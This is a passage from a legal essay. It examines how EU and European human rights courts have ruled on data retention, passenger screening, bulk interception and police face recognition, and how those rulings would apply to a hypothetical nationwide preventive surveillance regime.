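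| Measure | Aim that can justify it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Storing all users' names and contact details | Fighting any crime | No specific time limit |
| Storing the IP addresses from which people go online | Fighting serious crime, or a higher aim | Only for as long as strictly necessary |
| Storing traffic and location data for particular groups or areas | Fighting serious crime, or a higher aim | Objective reasons for choosing them; limited period, which the state may extend |
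| Storing or automatically analyzing everyone's traffic and location data | National security | Serious threat; limited period; independent review |
| Tracking phones live | Preventing terrorism | Only people validly suspected of involvement; prior approval except in urgent cases |

### Software that searches everyone's records

French law also let intelligence services have companies run software over all their users' data to detect patterns that might indicate a terrorist threat. The software did not name anyone at that stage, but the CJEU treated the data as personal because the authorities could later identify anyone the software flagged. It also held that the analysis was a particularly serious interference, whatever the authorities did with the results. The Charter would therefore still apply to a system that blurred faces until an investigation needed them, as Bostrom proposes.

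The Court allowed this analysis on the same conditions as storing everyone's data, and added requirements for the software. The software's criteria must be specific and reliable enough to find people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorist offenses. They may not treat a person's ethnicity, religion, politics or health as evidence of danger by itself, without regard to what the person has done. A human must re-examine each result before the authorities act against anyone, and the authorities must regularly check that the criteria and databases are reliable and up to date.

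Live tracking is subject to a stricter rule. Knowing where a phone is at every moment allows monitoring that is "virtually total", in the Court's words, so the state may track only people it has a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism. It must also notify them once doing so would no longer endanger its work. The Court made no exception for a serious national threat, so even a state that may search the whole population's records for suspicious patterns because of such a threat may not track everyone's movements live.

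These rules concern phone and internet records, and the Court has not applied them to a national network of cameras. If it did, the limit on live tracking would be a serious problem for preventive surveillance, which has to locate people in time to stop them. The government could reply that cameras which classify behavior without naming anyone analyze data rather than track people. That argument is plausible for a fixed street camera but much weaker for a tag that the state issues to a known person and that films wherever that person goes.

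### Screening every air passenger

The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) is the ruling most relevant to a preventive regime, because it concerns software that screens a large population for attackers nobody yet suspects. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send passenger name records (PNR data) to a special unit in each member state. The records include names, itineraries, contact and payment details, and baggage information. Before a flight lands or departs, the unit's software checks every passenger's record against databases and preset criteria, and staff review the matches.

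A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive, and the country's constitutional court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the directive itself was valid. The Court described the system as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance, but upheld the directive by interpreting it narrowly.

States may permanently screen every passenger on flights between the EU and other countries, without showing any current threat. The Court reasoned that leaving out certain groups or countries of origin would defeat the purpose of finding dangerous people among all passengers and let them evade the checks. A government could make the same argument for watching everyone in a city. The digital rights network EDRi called the outcome regrettable in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022). The ruling is also hard to reconcile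 with *Tele2*, in which the Court rejected a scheme partly because it covered people with no link to crime.

The best explanation for the difference is that airline screening is narrow. It collects limited data about one activity and speeds up security checks that travelers already face at borders. Police may use it only for terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel.

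The threat test also applies to travel within the EU. A state may screen all flights to and from other member states only for a limited period and only while it faces a terrorist threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable. Otherwise it must limit screening to particular routes, travel patterns or airports where there are signs of a problem. The same rules cover other forms of transport within the EU, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). A metro passenger going to work is more like these travelers than like someone entering the EU from outside.

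The CJEU also relied on the narrowness of the data when it found that the directive left intact the essence of the right to privacy, which no aim can outweigh. PNR data do not by themselves give a full overview of someone's private life, and the directive prohibits processing sensitive data such as religion or health. A tag that records its wearer's conversations and home life would give almost exactly that overview. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court had already held that a law giving authorities generalized access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right. If the Court treated spoken conversations the same way, even a threat to millions of lives could not justify recording them all.

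### Which criteria, and who may change them

The unit may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have issued an alert for. The CJEU refused to let it search intelligence services' other databases, since this could produce detailed profiles of people merely because they intended to fly.

The criteria are meant to find attackers who are not in any database. They must target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime, and must take into account evidence of innocence as well as guilt. The authorities may draw on experience of how offenders behave when preparing for a flight and travelling. They may not use criteria based on race, religion or political opinion, or neutral-looking criteria that put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage.

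The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. It added that AI can be so opaque that nobody can tell why a program flagged someone. Staff then could not properly review the match, and the passenger could not effectively challenge it in court.

It is unclear how much AI this excludes. A neural network that engineers train, test and then freeze does not change its own criteria, so a government could argue that it complies. But a frozen network can be as hard to explain as one that keeps learning. The problem is worse for a preventive regime, because software that judges hand movements in video would normally learn from examples, and its developers could not write down everything it had learned as a list of criteria. Legislators could remove the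 word "pre-determined" from the directive, but the right to an effective remedy comes from the Charter. Any replacement would still have to let a court examine why the system had flagged a person.

### Five wrong matches out of six

In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the automated matches found that at least five out of every six people had been flagged wrongly. The CJEU accepted that errors on this scale could limit the system's suitability, but did not consider it unsuitable, because the software had helped identify some passengers who posed a risk. Verfassungsblog (2023) treats the court's point about errors as a warning to governments that high error rates may undermine a system's proportionality.

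The Court relied heavily on human review to catch the errors. Staff need clear, objective rules for checking each match, and must keep records of their work. They may not pass a match to the police if they find no grounds for reasonable suspicion or have reason to think the result is discriminatory. The police must give the human assessment priority where it differs from the software's. A passenger who wants to sue must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. The judge who hears the case must be able to examine the criteria.

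A preventive regime would probably have a much higher error rate. In the earlier example of a country with 80 real plotters and 8,000 innocent people flagged, about 99 of every 100 matches would be wrong. The passenger figure also understates the errors in airline screening, because a match that survived review was only someone the police had reason to examine further, not necessarily a terrorist. Airline screening also had some demonstrated successes, which a system designed to stop an unprecedented catastrophe might lack for decades. The Court set no maximum error rate, so a government could argue that preventing a massacre justifies 99 false alarms. The government would still need enough trained staff to make the review genuine.

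The CJEU also restricted how long data may be stored. The directive provides for storage for five years, with some details masked after six months. The Court accepted storing every passenger's data for the first six months, because investigators need time to look for people whom the first check missed. After that, the unit may keep a passenger's data only if there is objective evidence of a risk, such as a match that staff have confirmed. A preventive regime under this rule could not build a lifelong record of each resident in case it became useful later.

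Belgium also wanted its intelligence services to use the data for their general monitoring work. The Court held that the directive allows only the purposes it lists, and that states may not keep the data in a single database that officials can also consult for other purposes. Police generally need approval from a court or an independent authority to look up stored data later, and the passenger unit cannot give that approval.

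### Has the Court become more permissive?

The Court still generally bans storing everyone's data to fight crime. In *SpaceNet* (2022), it rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten weeks. These periods were much shorter than those in the old EU directive, but even a few weeks of data can reveal a great deal about someone's life.

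The Court has softened its position on less revealing data. In 2020 it held that storing everyone's IP addresses was a serious interference, which only the need to fight serious crime or a graver danger could justify. In a case about a French agency that sends warnings to people suspected of online piracy, the CJEU (2024) allowed such storage for ordinary offenses, provided that companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data. This separation prevents anyone from combining the data to draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. The Court recognized that an IP address may be the only way to identify someone who commits an offense online.

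Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court, proposed going much further in a September 3, 2026 opinion on a Belgian law adopted in 2022 to replace one struck down after *La Quadrature du Net*. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would let states store everyone's traffic and location data for any purpose the ePrivacy Directive recognizes, including fighting crime, under strict conditions. Companies would have to keep the categories of data strictly separate for the whole storage period. Szpunar thinks the Belgian law does not meet this requirement, and objects that it lets companies decide in some cases which data to keep and for how long. His opinion does not bind the judges, who were beginning their deliberations when he delivered it.

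If the judges agree with Szpunar, states will be able to store far more data than they can today, without having to show a threat to national security. But a preventive regime would gain less from this than it might seem. To recognize preparations for an attack, it would have to combine information about where people go, whom they meet and what they buy, and the separation he proposes is meant to prevent that.

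### Can a permanent danger justify permanent surveillance?

A government could argue that the threat test places no real limit on surveillance meant to prevent catastrophes. If one person in a million would destroy civilization given the chance, an attempt is always foreseeable somewhere in a large country. The government could therefore order surveillance for a year and renew the order indefinitely, showing the reviewing court the same statistics each time.

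This argument is weak until a suitable weapon exists. The CJEU distinguishes a threat to national security from the "general and permanent risk" of serious crime, partly because a national security threat involves specific circumstances. A prediction that an unknown person may one day use an unknown technology doesn't identify any. Most countries could make the same prediction in any year, so accepting it would remove the distinction between a state under threat and any other state.

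The argument is much stronger once people know how to make the weapon. Suppose someone publishes a workable method for producing a pandemic virus with cheap equipment, and police in two countries arrest people who have tried it. The Court's test does not require the government to know who will try next, or where. The published method and the two arrests would probably be solid grounds for foreseeing another attempt, and they would be just as solid a year later, because nobody can make the method secret again.

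The CJEU accepted that a state may renew an order for general data retention because a threat is "ongoing", and it set no maximum number of renewals. In April 2021, France's highest administrative court allowed general retention to continue because of the terrorist threat, on condition that the government regularly reassess that threat. The prime minister issued a one-year order in October 2021 and another in October 2022.

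However, the Court also held that retention "cannot be systematic in nature" and must remain an exception. Retention that a government renews every year for thirty years is hard to describe as an exception, even if each order is lawful. The Court has not explained how to apply both principles to a danger that never ends. A national judge could insist on new evidence at each renewal, or could decide that the original evidence of a permanent danger is still enough. If judges approved every renewal, *La Quadrature du Net* would let the state store and screen everyone's phone and internet records, but the state could still track people in real time only if it had a valid reason to suspect them.

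## When does the European Court of Human Rights accept bulk surveillance?

The EU Charter may not apply when an intelligence service collects data itself, without ordering companies to supply it. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies, and it has no general exemption for national security. Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence, and it requires even surveillance that serves national security to be lawful and "necessary in a democratic society".

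The European Court of Human Rights has never held that bulk surveillance fails this test in every case. Its leading judgment, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), concerned British interception of internet traffic. The judges unanimously found that the program violated Article 8, but most also accepted that a state may run a similar program with better safeguards. A government defending a preventive regime would rely on that second point.

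### What "lawful" and "necessary" mean when surveillance is secret

Surveillance is lawful only if a statute permits it and people can find the rules and learn from them, in broad terms, when the state may use its powers. The rules need not let suspects predict when agents will start listening, since suspects would then stop talking. But officials who work in secret can easily abuse their discretion, so the Court requires clear and detailed limits on it.

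In surveillance cases, the Court usually considers legality and necessity together, asking whether national law contains enough safeguards to keep the surveillance to what is necessary. As a result, the judges concentrate on who authorizes the surveillance and who checks it, and spend much less time on whether the benefits justify monitoring so many people. Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, argue that the Court has "effectively abandoned structured proportionality review" in mass surveillance cases and made national security a de facto exception to Article 8. That is slightly too strong, because governments keep losing these cases, though they tend to lose over procedures, which a parliament can fix.

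### From wiretaps to whole networks

In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a German law that let the state monitor mail and phone calls without telling the targets afterwards. According to *Mass surveillance*, the Court's factsheet on its case law, the Court warned in that judgment that powers of secret surveillance are typical of a police state and tolerable only where strictly necessary to safeguard democratic institutions.

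*Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) concerned untargeted monitoring, in which German intelligence searched international communications for catchwords. The Court rejected the complaint. It applied six requirements from its wiretapping cases, under which the law must specify:

- the offenses that can justify interception
- the categories of people whose communications the state may intercept
- how long interception may last
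- how officials examine, use and store the material
- what precautions they take when sharing it
- when they must erase it

Several later judgments were stricter. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Court criticized orders that named no person or phone number and let the authorities intercept every call in the area of a crime. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), it objected to counterterrorism powers that could reach virtually anyone in the country, and required individual suspicion for each measure. *Tanrıkulu v. Turkey* (2017) is the closest of these cases to a preventive regime. There, the Court faulted a Turkish court's decision to allow the interception of anyone's calls and electronic messages in Turkey to prevent terrorist crimes.

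These cases suggested that the Court might eventually reject untargeted surveillance altogether. Ní Loideáin (2021) concludes in *Bulk Surveillance* that *Big Brother Watch* ended any such shift.

### Who may complain

People under secret surveillance can rarely prove it, so if only proven victims could sue, most programs could not be challenged. The Court relaxed this rule in *Klass* and set out the current test in *Zakharov*. It first asks whether the law could affect the applicant, for instance by covering every user of a phone network. It then asks whether national courts offer an effective remedy to someone who merely suspects surveillance. If they don't, the existence of the law is enough to bring a case. If they do, applicants must show that something about their own situation puts them at risk of surveillance.

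The Court applies this test generously to bulk interception. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), it said that the level of persuasion needed "cannot be unreasonably high", according to Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders*. The applicants lived abroad, but British agencies had interfered with their communications in Britain. The Court compared this to searching a house while its owner is out of the country, according to Computer Weekly's *GCHQ breached privacy rights of IT professional and security researcher*. Governments still contest victim status, but in *Case of Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026) the Court dismissed such an objection and found that Bulgaria had violated the right to respect for the home and correspondence.

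Opponents of a preventive regime would have little trouble establishing standing, because the system would record everyone and people whom the state makes wear a tag would know it was watching them. Complaining about being misclassified would be harder, because people might never learn that the software had flagged them.

### How Britain intercepted internet traffic

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about American and British surveillance. They described TEMPORA, a program run by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. They also described KARMA POLICE, which, according to *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe's highest human rights court*, aimed to hold a browsing profile "for every visible user on the internet". Sixteen applicants, mostly campaign groups and journalists, brought three cases to the European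 Court of Human Rights. The British government would neither confirm nor deny that it had intercepted anyone's messages, so the national tribunal that first heard one of the cases had to decide it on assumed facts.

Internet traffic travels through about 100,000 "bearers", mainly undersea fiber-optic cables. GCHQ tapped some of them, choosing those most likely to carry useful intelligence. One system compared the traffic with "strong selectors", such as a suspect's email address, and immediately discarded everything that didn't match. A second system kept traffic from fewer bearers for a few days so that it could run more complex queries. These searches produced an index, and analysts could open only what was on it. They read a very small proportion of what GCHQ collected.

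A government minister issued the warrants, which were meant for "external" communications, those with at least one end outside the British Islands. This category included much of what people in Britain did on social media and foreign websites. The law also let GCHQ collect purely domestic messages if it could not avoid them while intercepting external ones.

### Intrusion that grows at each stage

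The Court divided bulk interception into four stages and held that Article 8 applies to all of them, and that the intrusion increases with each stage. It rejected Britain's argument that meaningful interference with privacy occurred only when the system selected a message for an analyst to examine.

| Stage of bulk interception | Nearest steps in a preventive regime | The Court's assessment |
|---|---|---|
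| Intercepting traffic and keeping it at first | Capture, store | Not a particularly significant interference if the agency immediately discards the material |
| Searching it automatically with selectors | Identify, classify by machine | More intrusive; may begin to target individuals |
| Examination by analysts | Review by humans | Need for safeguards at its highest |
| Keeping, using and sharing the results | Store, intervene | Needs its own limits on storage and sharing |

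This scale would help a government whose cameras deleted almost everything within seconds. The Court graded the intrusion on each individual and did not add up the small intrusions on millions of people. In the earlier hypothetical country of 80 million, nearly all residents would face only the lowest levels of interference, and about 8,000 innocent people a year would reach the stage where a human examines the material.

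However, a preventive regime could not delete everything so quickly. Someone who assembles a weapon over several months may do nothing suspicious on any single day, so the state would have to keep earlier recordings to see the pattern. The Court treats merely storing data about someone's private life as an interference, even if the data is in code that few people can read.

### Wide discretion to start, less in running it

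The Convention leaves governments some room for judgment, which the Court calls the "margin of appreciation". In *Big Brother Watch*, the Court allowed a wide margin in deciding to set up a bulk interception regime and a narrower one in running it.

The European Court of Human Rights gave two main reasons for the wide margin. The first was that international networks of terrorists, criminals and hackers use technology that helps them avoid detection. The second was that Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, after studying a great deal of secret evidence, had concluded that no combination of targeted interception, informants and commercial cyber-defense products could replace bulk interception.

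The Court then relaxed its older requirements. It held that the rules on listing offenses and categories of people did not readily fit bulk interception, and that "reasonable suspicion" was less relevant because its purpose is "in principle preventive". This passage helps a government that wants a preventive regime more than any other in the judgment, because such a regime also has to look for people nobody yet suspects.

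In return, the Court demanded what it called "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage. An independent body must authorize the operation at the start, and others must supervise it and review it afterwards. National law must clearly define eight things:

1. the grounds on which the state may authorize bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which it may intercept an individual's communications;
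3. the procedure for authorization;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for passing it to others;
6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and when officials must destroy the material;
7. how an independent authority supervises compliance, and what it can do about violations;
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and what it can do about violations.

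Most of these criteria list subjects the law must cover without setting how strict it has to be. The Court was more specific about a few. The body that authorizes the operation must be independent of the government, though it need not be a court. It must know the operation's purpose, the communication routes likely to be intercepted and at least the categories of search terms. Before analysts use a search term tied to an identifiable person, they must justify it in writing and someone else in the agency must approve it. Anyone who suspects their communications were intercepted must be able to complain to an independent body that gives reasons for its decisions and can order the agency to stop.

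The Court weighs the criteria together in a "global assessment" of the whole system, including any evidence of actual abuse, so a strong safeguard can make up for a weak one.

### What the British system lacked

Three defects decided the case. A minister, rather than an independent body, authorized the warrants. The warrant applications did not state the categories of search terms. Analysts could search for a particular person's messages without prior approval from anyone else in the agency. The Court also criticized the certificates that limited what analysts could read for using phrases as broad as "material providing intelligence on terrorism".

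Britain did better on supervision. In 2016, an independent commissioner's office inspected 970 warrants, equivalent to 61 percent of those in force at the end of the year. Anyone who suspected interception could complain to a special tribunal, which could see secret files and cancel warrants. The judges praised both safeguards but held that they did not make up for the defects.

All 17 judges found that the program violated Article 8, according to *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights' press release on the ruling. They also unanimously found that the program violated freedom of expression by failing to protect journalists' confidential material, and that Britain's rules for obtaining communications data from phone and internet companies violated both rights. But the Court upheld, by 12 votes to 5, the rules under which Britain requested intercepted material from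 foreign agencies.

None of the three defects concerned how many people the program affected, so Britain could correct them all without intercepting fewer messages. Parliament had already replaced the law in 2016. A judicial commissioner must now approve a minister's bulk warrant, an arrangement known as the "double lock". Ní Loideáin doubts that this meets the demand for independent authorization. The objection is weaker than it was under the old law because the commissioner can refuse approval, but how strong it remains depends on how closely the commissioner examines the minister's reasons.

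### Two kinds of dissatisfied judge

Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak accepted most of the majority's framework but wanted fixed minimum standards, so that other safeguards could not make up for a failure to meet one. They would have required a judge's approval and something like reasonable suspicion before agents looked at an identified person's messages. They also disagreed that the first stage is a minor intrusion, because by then the state already holds the communications of perhaps millions of people. People who think it probably has theirs may become more careful about what they say, whom they meet and whether they run for office. The same reasoning would apply more strongly to cameras in every street.

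Judge Pinto de Albuquerque went further and would have banned untargeted interception. He thought the Convention allowed the state to search only for the communications of people it reasonably suspected. He wrote that a society that treats everyone as a potential suspect is "more akin to a police state than to a democratic society". He counted 23 European states that explicitly or implicitly prohibited untargeted bulk interception and seven that practiced it, and concluded that any European consensus was against it.

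He also identified a loophole in the Court's decision on foreign intelligence. Suppose one Londoner messages another through an American server. The interception needs independent authorization if GCHQ copies the message as it leaves Britain, but not if the NSA copies it at the other end of the cable and gives it to GCHQ. The majority forbade states to use requests to foreign agencies to evade their own duties, but the dissenters thought someone also had to enforce that rule. Two governments could exploit the same loophole by watching each other's residents.

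### Sweden's court, and what it did not solve

On the same day, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021). The applicant was a foundation that feared Sweden's signals intelligence agency, the FRA, might have intercepted its messages. It had not gone to a Swedish court first because it believed Sweden offered no effective remedy. The judges unanimously rejected the government's objection that the foundation was not a victim.

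Sweden already had the independent authorization that Britain lacked. A special court approved each operation for up to six months, usually after hearing a representative who argued for privacy. The court had to examine the conditions again before granting any extension. An inspectorate had carried out 102 inspections in eight years. The FRA could not intercept signals between two people in Sweden, and had to destroy any it picked up by mistake.

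The Court nevertheless found a violation, by 15 votes to 2. Swedish law did not require the FRA to consider individuals' privacy before sending material to foreign partners. People who complained received no reasoned decision, and the inspectorate that handled their complaints might have to judge its own earlier supervision. Swedish law also lacked a clear rule on destroying material that contained no personal data, a gap the Court considered less serious. Sweden's failings came near the end of the process, unlike Britain's main failings, which came when it authorized interception.

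The list of purposes in the Swedish law is especially relevant to preventing catastrophes because it includes tracking the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Court found the law's grounds for interception "clearly circumscribed". In a separate opinion, Pinto de Albuquerque objected that another purpose, external military threats, extended to developments that might become dangerous only in the long term. The majority's acceptance of the list suggests that the Court may not require an imminent attack before allowing bulk collection for foreign intelligence. Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) sides with critics who see the two judgments as normalizing mass surveillance.

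### Could the same reasoning cover cameras at home?

Both judgments concerned the interception of communications, mainly for foreign intelligence, but a government could try to extend their reasoning to domestic biometric surveillance. The Court accepted that a search for unknown attackers cannot begin with a suspect. Private messages can reveal at least as much as a walk down the street, so it might seem odd to let software search only the messages. The Court has also applied the same protection to different surveillance techniques. *Legal Constraints*, a chapter of a British report on surveillance powers, explains that in *Bykov v. Russia* the Court protected a bugged live conversation in the same way as an intercepted call. A government could argue that the same exceptions should therefore apply too.

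A government could also defend a camera network with an argument that the Dutch government made in *Big Brother Watch*. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment, the Dutch government argued that bulk interception is not automatically more intrusive than targeted interception. Officials probably analyze nearly everything they collect with a targeted wiretap, but they examine only a fraction of what they intercept in bulk. A government could likewise argue that a camera network intrudes less on most people than a detective following them would.

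There are good reasons to think the Court would resist bulk surveillance of a state's own population. It stressed that bulk interception generally targets international communications, and often people abroad whom the state could not monitor in other ways. It also referred to "serious external threats", but Bostrom's lone attacker may have no foreign connections. The Court noted that states may have less intrusive means of obtaining the communications of people on their own territory. Police there can also question neighbors, search a flat with a warrant or put a suspect under observation.

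Pinto de Albuquerque called the distinction between foreign and domestic surveillance unrealistic. Britain said that each week analysts might make many thousands of searches of communications data about people known or believed to be in the country. A government could cite that figure to argue that the Court has already tolerated a good deal of domestic surveillance. But tolerating searches of domestic data collected through a foreign intelligence program is different from approving a program whose purpose is to watch everyone at home.

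A legislature could meet several of the eight criteria by writing rules on authorization, search categories, storage and complaints. The second criterion, on when the state may intercept an individual's communications, would be harder to meet. The British rules met it because they confined interception to the bearers most likely to carry valuable external communications. A preventive regime would allow interception always and everywhere, so its rule would be clear but would not limit surveillance.

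The consequences for individuals differ too. British law generally kept intercepted material out of court proceedings, whereas a preventive regime is meant to let officers stop people before they act. Such a regime would also measure people's bodies, which the Court has treated more strictly in *Marper*, on police databases of DNA and fingerprints, and in *Glukhin*, on face recognition. Finally, a system built to stop an unprecedented attack would have no track record comparable to the secret evidence that persuaded Britain's reviewer.

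The judgments probably don't support a permanent nationwide biometric surveillance regime, at least without a formal derogation in an emergency. They would better support a system limited to a border or to people linked to a foreign threat.

### Access to everyone's messages

*Podchasov v. Russia*, decided in February 2024, makes the extension to domestic surveillance even harder. Russian law required messaging services to store records of all communications for a year and their contents for six months, and to give the security services access. In 2017, the Federal Security Service ordered Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do this for their end-to-end encrypted chats without creating a weakness that affected all its users. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, complained to the Court.

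The Court unanimously found a violation. It held that forcing a company to weaken encryption for everyone was disproportionate, because criminals could exploit the weakness and the state could use it for general surveillance. It accepted that encryption also helps criminals, but noted that investigators have other ways to pursue them. The reasoning resembles an objection to the freedom tag, which would expose everyone's conversations to find a few dangerous people.

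The judges added that a law giving the authorities generalized access to the content of communications, without sufficient safeguards, impairs the "very essence" of the right to private life. The EU Court used similar language in *Schrems*, but without the qualification about safeguards. Because of that qualification, a government could argue that well-supervised access to everyone's conversations might still be lawful. The European Court of Human Rights has not said whether any safeguards would be sufficient.

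Governments lost two other cases that year about data on people in their own countries. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia*, the Court ruled against a law that made phone companies keep everyone's communications data for 14 months. In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska v. Poland*, it found violations in the rules on secret surveillance and on the general storage of communications data. A government would certainly point out that neither case involved a threat that could kill millions. But companies in those two countries had to store only records of everyone's communications, while a preventive regime would also record what people do and say when they are not using a phone.

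## How do European courts treat police face recognition and biometric databases?

A preventive regime would need reference data on the whole population to identify any stranger on camera. The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter about storing such data than about intercepting messages in bulk.

### Fingerprints and DNA of people never convicted

In January 2001, British police arrested an eleven-year-old boy, known in the case as S., for attempted robbery. Two months later they arrested Michael Marper for harassing his partner. They took fingerprints and DNA samples from both. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper after the couple reconciled. The police refused to destroy the records, which a new law let them keep indefinitely, and the British courts upheld the refusal.

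In *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8. It held that storing personal data directly affects a person's private life, even if nobody uses the data, and rejected the government's argument that a stored record has no significant effect unless it matches evidence from a later crime. Tissue samples are the most sensitive because they contain genetic and health information, but the Court held that storing fingerprints also interferes with private life. It compared fingerprints to photographs and voice samples, so its reasoning extends easily to faces.

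Britain's DNA database held about 181,000 profiles that police would previously have had to destroy. Police had linked 8,251 of them to evidence from crime scenes, in cases that included 109 murders and 116 rapes. The judges noted that these figures did not show how many links had led to convictions, or whether police needed to keep the data forever. They accepted that the larger database had helped to detect and prevent crime, but still ruled against Britain.

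The Court objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the power. Police could keep the data however minor the alleged offense and however young the suspect, with no time limit or independent review. No other jurisdiction in the Council of Europe appeared to go as far as England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and this consensus narrowed Britain's discretion. The Court added that a state "claiming a pioneer role" in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance, which would apply to the first country to build a preventive regime.

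### Photographs, and people who were convicted

In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to a convicted man. Police in Northern Ireland arrested Fergus Gaughran for drunk driving in 2008. He pleaded guilty, and a court fined him £50 and banned him from driving for a year. The police planned to keep his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely, although the law treated his conviction as spent after five years.

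The UK Supreme Court had considered this proportionate, noting that the photograph was in a standalone database that could not match faces. The Strasbourg judges disagreed because the police had not considered how serious the offense was or whether they still needed the data, and Gaughran had no real chance of a review. They also held that storing a police photograph interferes with private life when the police might apply face recognition to it.

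Long storage can be lawful under narrower rules. German law allowed indefinite storage of data on people convicted of serious or repeated offenses, but required the federal police to check at least every ten years whether they still needed it. The extracts in Police Human Rights Resources' *Gaughran v. The United Kingdom* explain that the Court dismissed a complaint about those rules as manifestly ill-founded.

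### A database of everyone

A permanent police database of every resident's face would have nearly all the features that the Court criticized. It would include children and people never suspected of a crime, and it would keep their data indefinitely. Regular reviews, which helped persuade the Court to accept the German rules, would achieve little if living in the country were the only reason for keeping someone's face on file.

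A government defending a universal database could point out that *Marper* concerned only people suspected but not convicted of ordinary crimes. The judges worried that police were treating innocent people like convicts, but a register of everyone would not single anybody out. In Gaughran's case, the High Court in Northern Ireland said a universal database would be "of immense help" against crime and treated the question as one of balance.

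The point about stigma is sound, but it addresses only one of the Court's objections. The scale of the harm is a better argument for the government, which would still have to show that identifying everyone helps find attackers whom nobody suspects.

Many states already hold passport photographs of much of their population, so they would not have to collect new ones for face recognition. But in *Gaughran* the Court looked at what police could do with a picture, which suggests that connecting the passport register to street cameras would probably be a new interference that needed its own justification.

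### A protester in the Moscow metro

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of him on a public Telegram channel. His name was not given, but the police identified him in less than two days. A week after the protest they arrested him at a metro station and, by his account, told him that face recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 rubles (about €283) for not notifying the authorities in advance. Lone protesters normally did not have to give notice, but the court classified the cardboard figure as a "quickly (de)assembled object", which made notice compulsory.

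In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used face recognition to identify Glukhin, although he could not prove it because Russian law did not require them to record its use. Russia had offered no other explanation for identifying him so quickly, had not denied using the technology, and had cited a decree on metro cameras as part of its legal basis. The ruling makes it harder for a state to defeat such complaints by keeping no records.

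The judges unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. They called the measures "particularly intrusive" and required the highest level of justification for live face recognition. Russia had very little justification, since Glukhin's offense was not a crime under Russian law and he had not blocked traffic, damaged anything or threatened anyone. The Court added that using face recognition against peaceful protesters could discourage other people from protesting.

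The Court also doubted that Russian law was precise enough. The law let the authorities process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which seemed to cover any court case. It did not limit the purposes of face recognition or the categories of people whom police could target. The government cited no rules on authorization or supervision.

The Court did not decide whether police face recognition can be justified in general. It accepted that the fight against terrorism and organized crime depends heavily on modern identification techniques, and it weighed the seriousness of the offense among other factors. Cocito (2024) reads *Glukhin v. Russia* to mean that the technology is highly intrusive but compatible with fundamental rights. That seems right, and a search for a known terrorist in a station could well pass the Court's test.

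A network like Moscow's, which had more than 220,000 cameras with live face recognition by 2022, would be much harder to defend. The Court did not rule on the network as a whole, but it expects the law to limit whom police may target, and a regime that targets everyone has no such limit.

### Who is on the list, and where are the cameras?

The Convention binds the United Kingdom, but the AI Act does not, so British police can scan crowds for wanted people in ways that EU law forbids. No British statute deals specifically with live face recognition, so the police rely on their common-law duty to prevent and detect crime. British courts have accepted this as a legal basis because the cameras involve no physical intrusion, such as entering a home or taking a DNA swab.

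Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of face recognition and won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) summarize the ruling in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The force's rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist. Besides suspects and people wanted on a warrant, they allowed "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. They also contained no criteria for where police could use the cameras. The court found that these gaps left individual officers so much discretion that the interference with Bridges's privacy was not "in accordance with the law".

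The Court of Appeal also found that the force's data protection impact assessment did not properly address the risks to the people scanned, because the force had assumed that its cameras did not infringe Article 8. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects different groups. It had never checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The court did not find that the software was biased, but held that the police should have checked.

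Bridges lost on proportionality, and that part of the ruling is more useful to a government that wants to watch everyone. The Court of Appeal considered the effect on a passerby who was not on the watchlist negligible. It added that the number of people affected did not give this effect more weight, because the question was one of "judgment not multiplication". On that reasoning, the number of people scanned would add little to the case against a national network.

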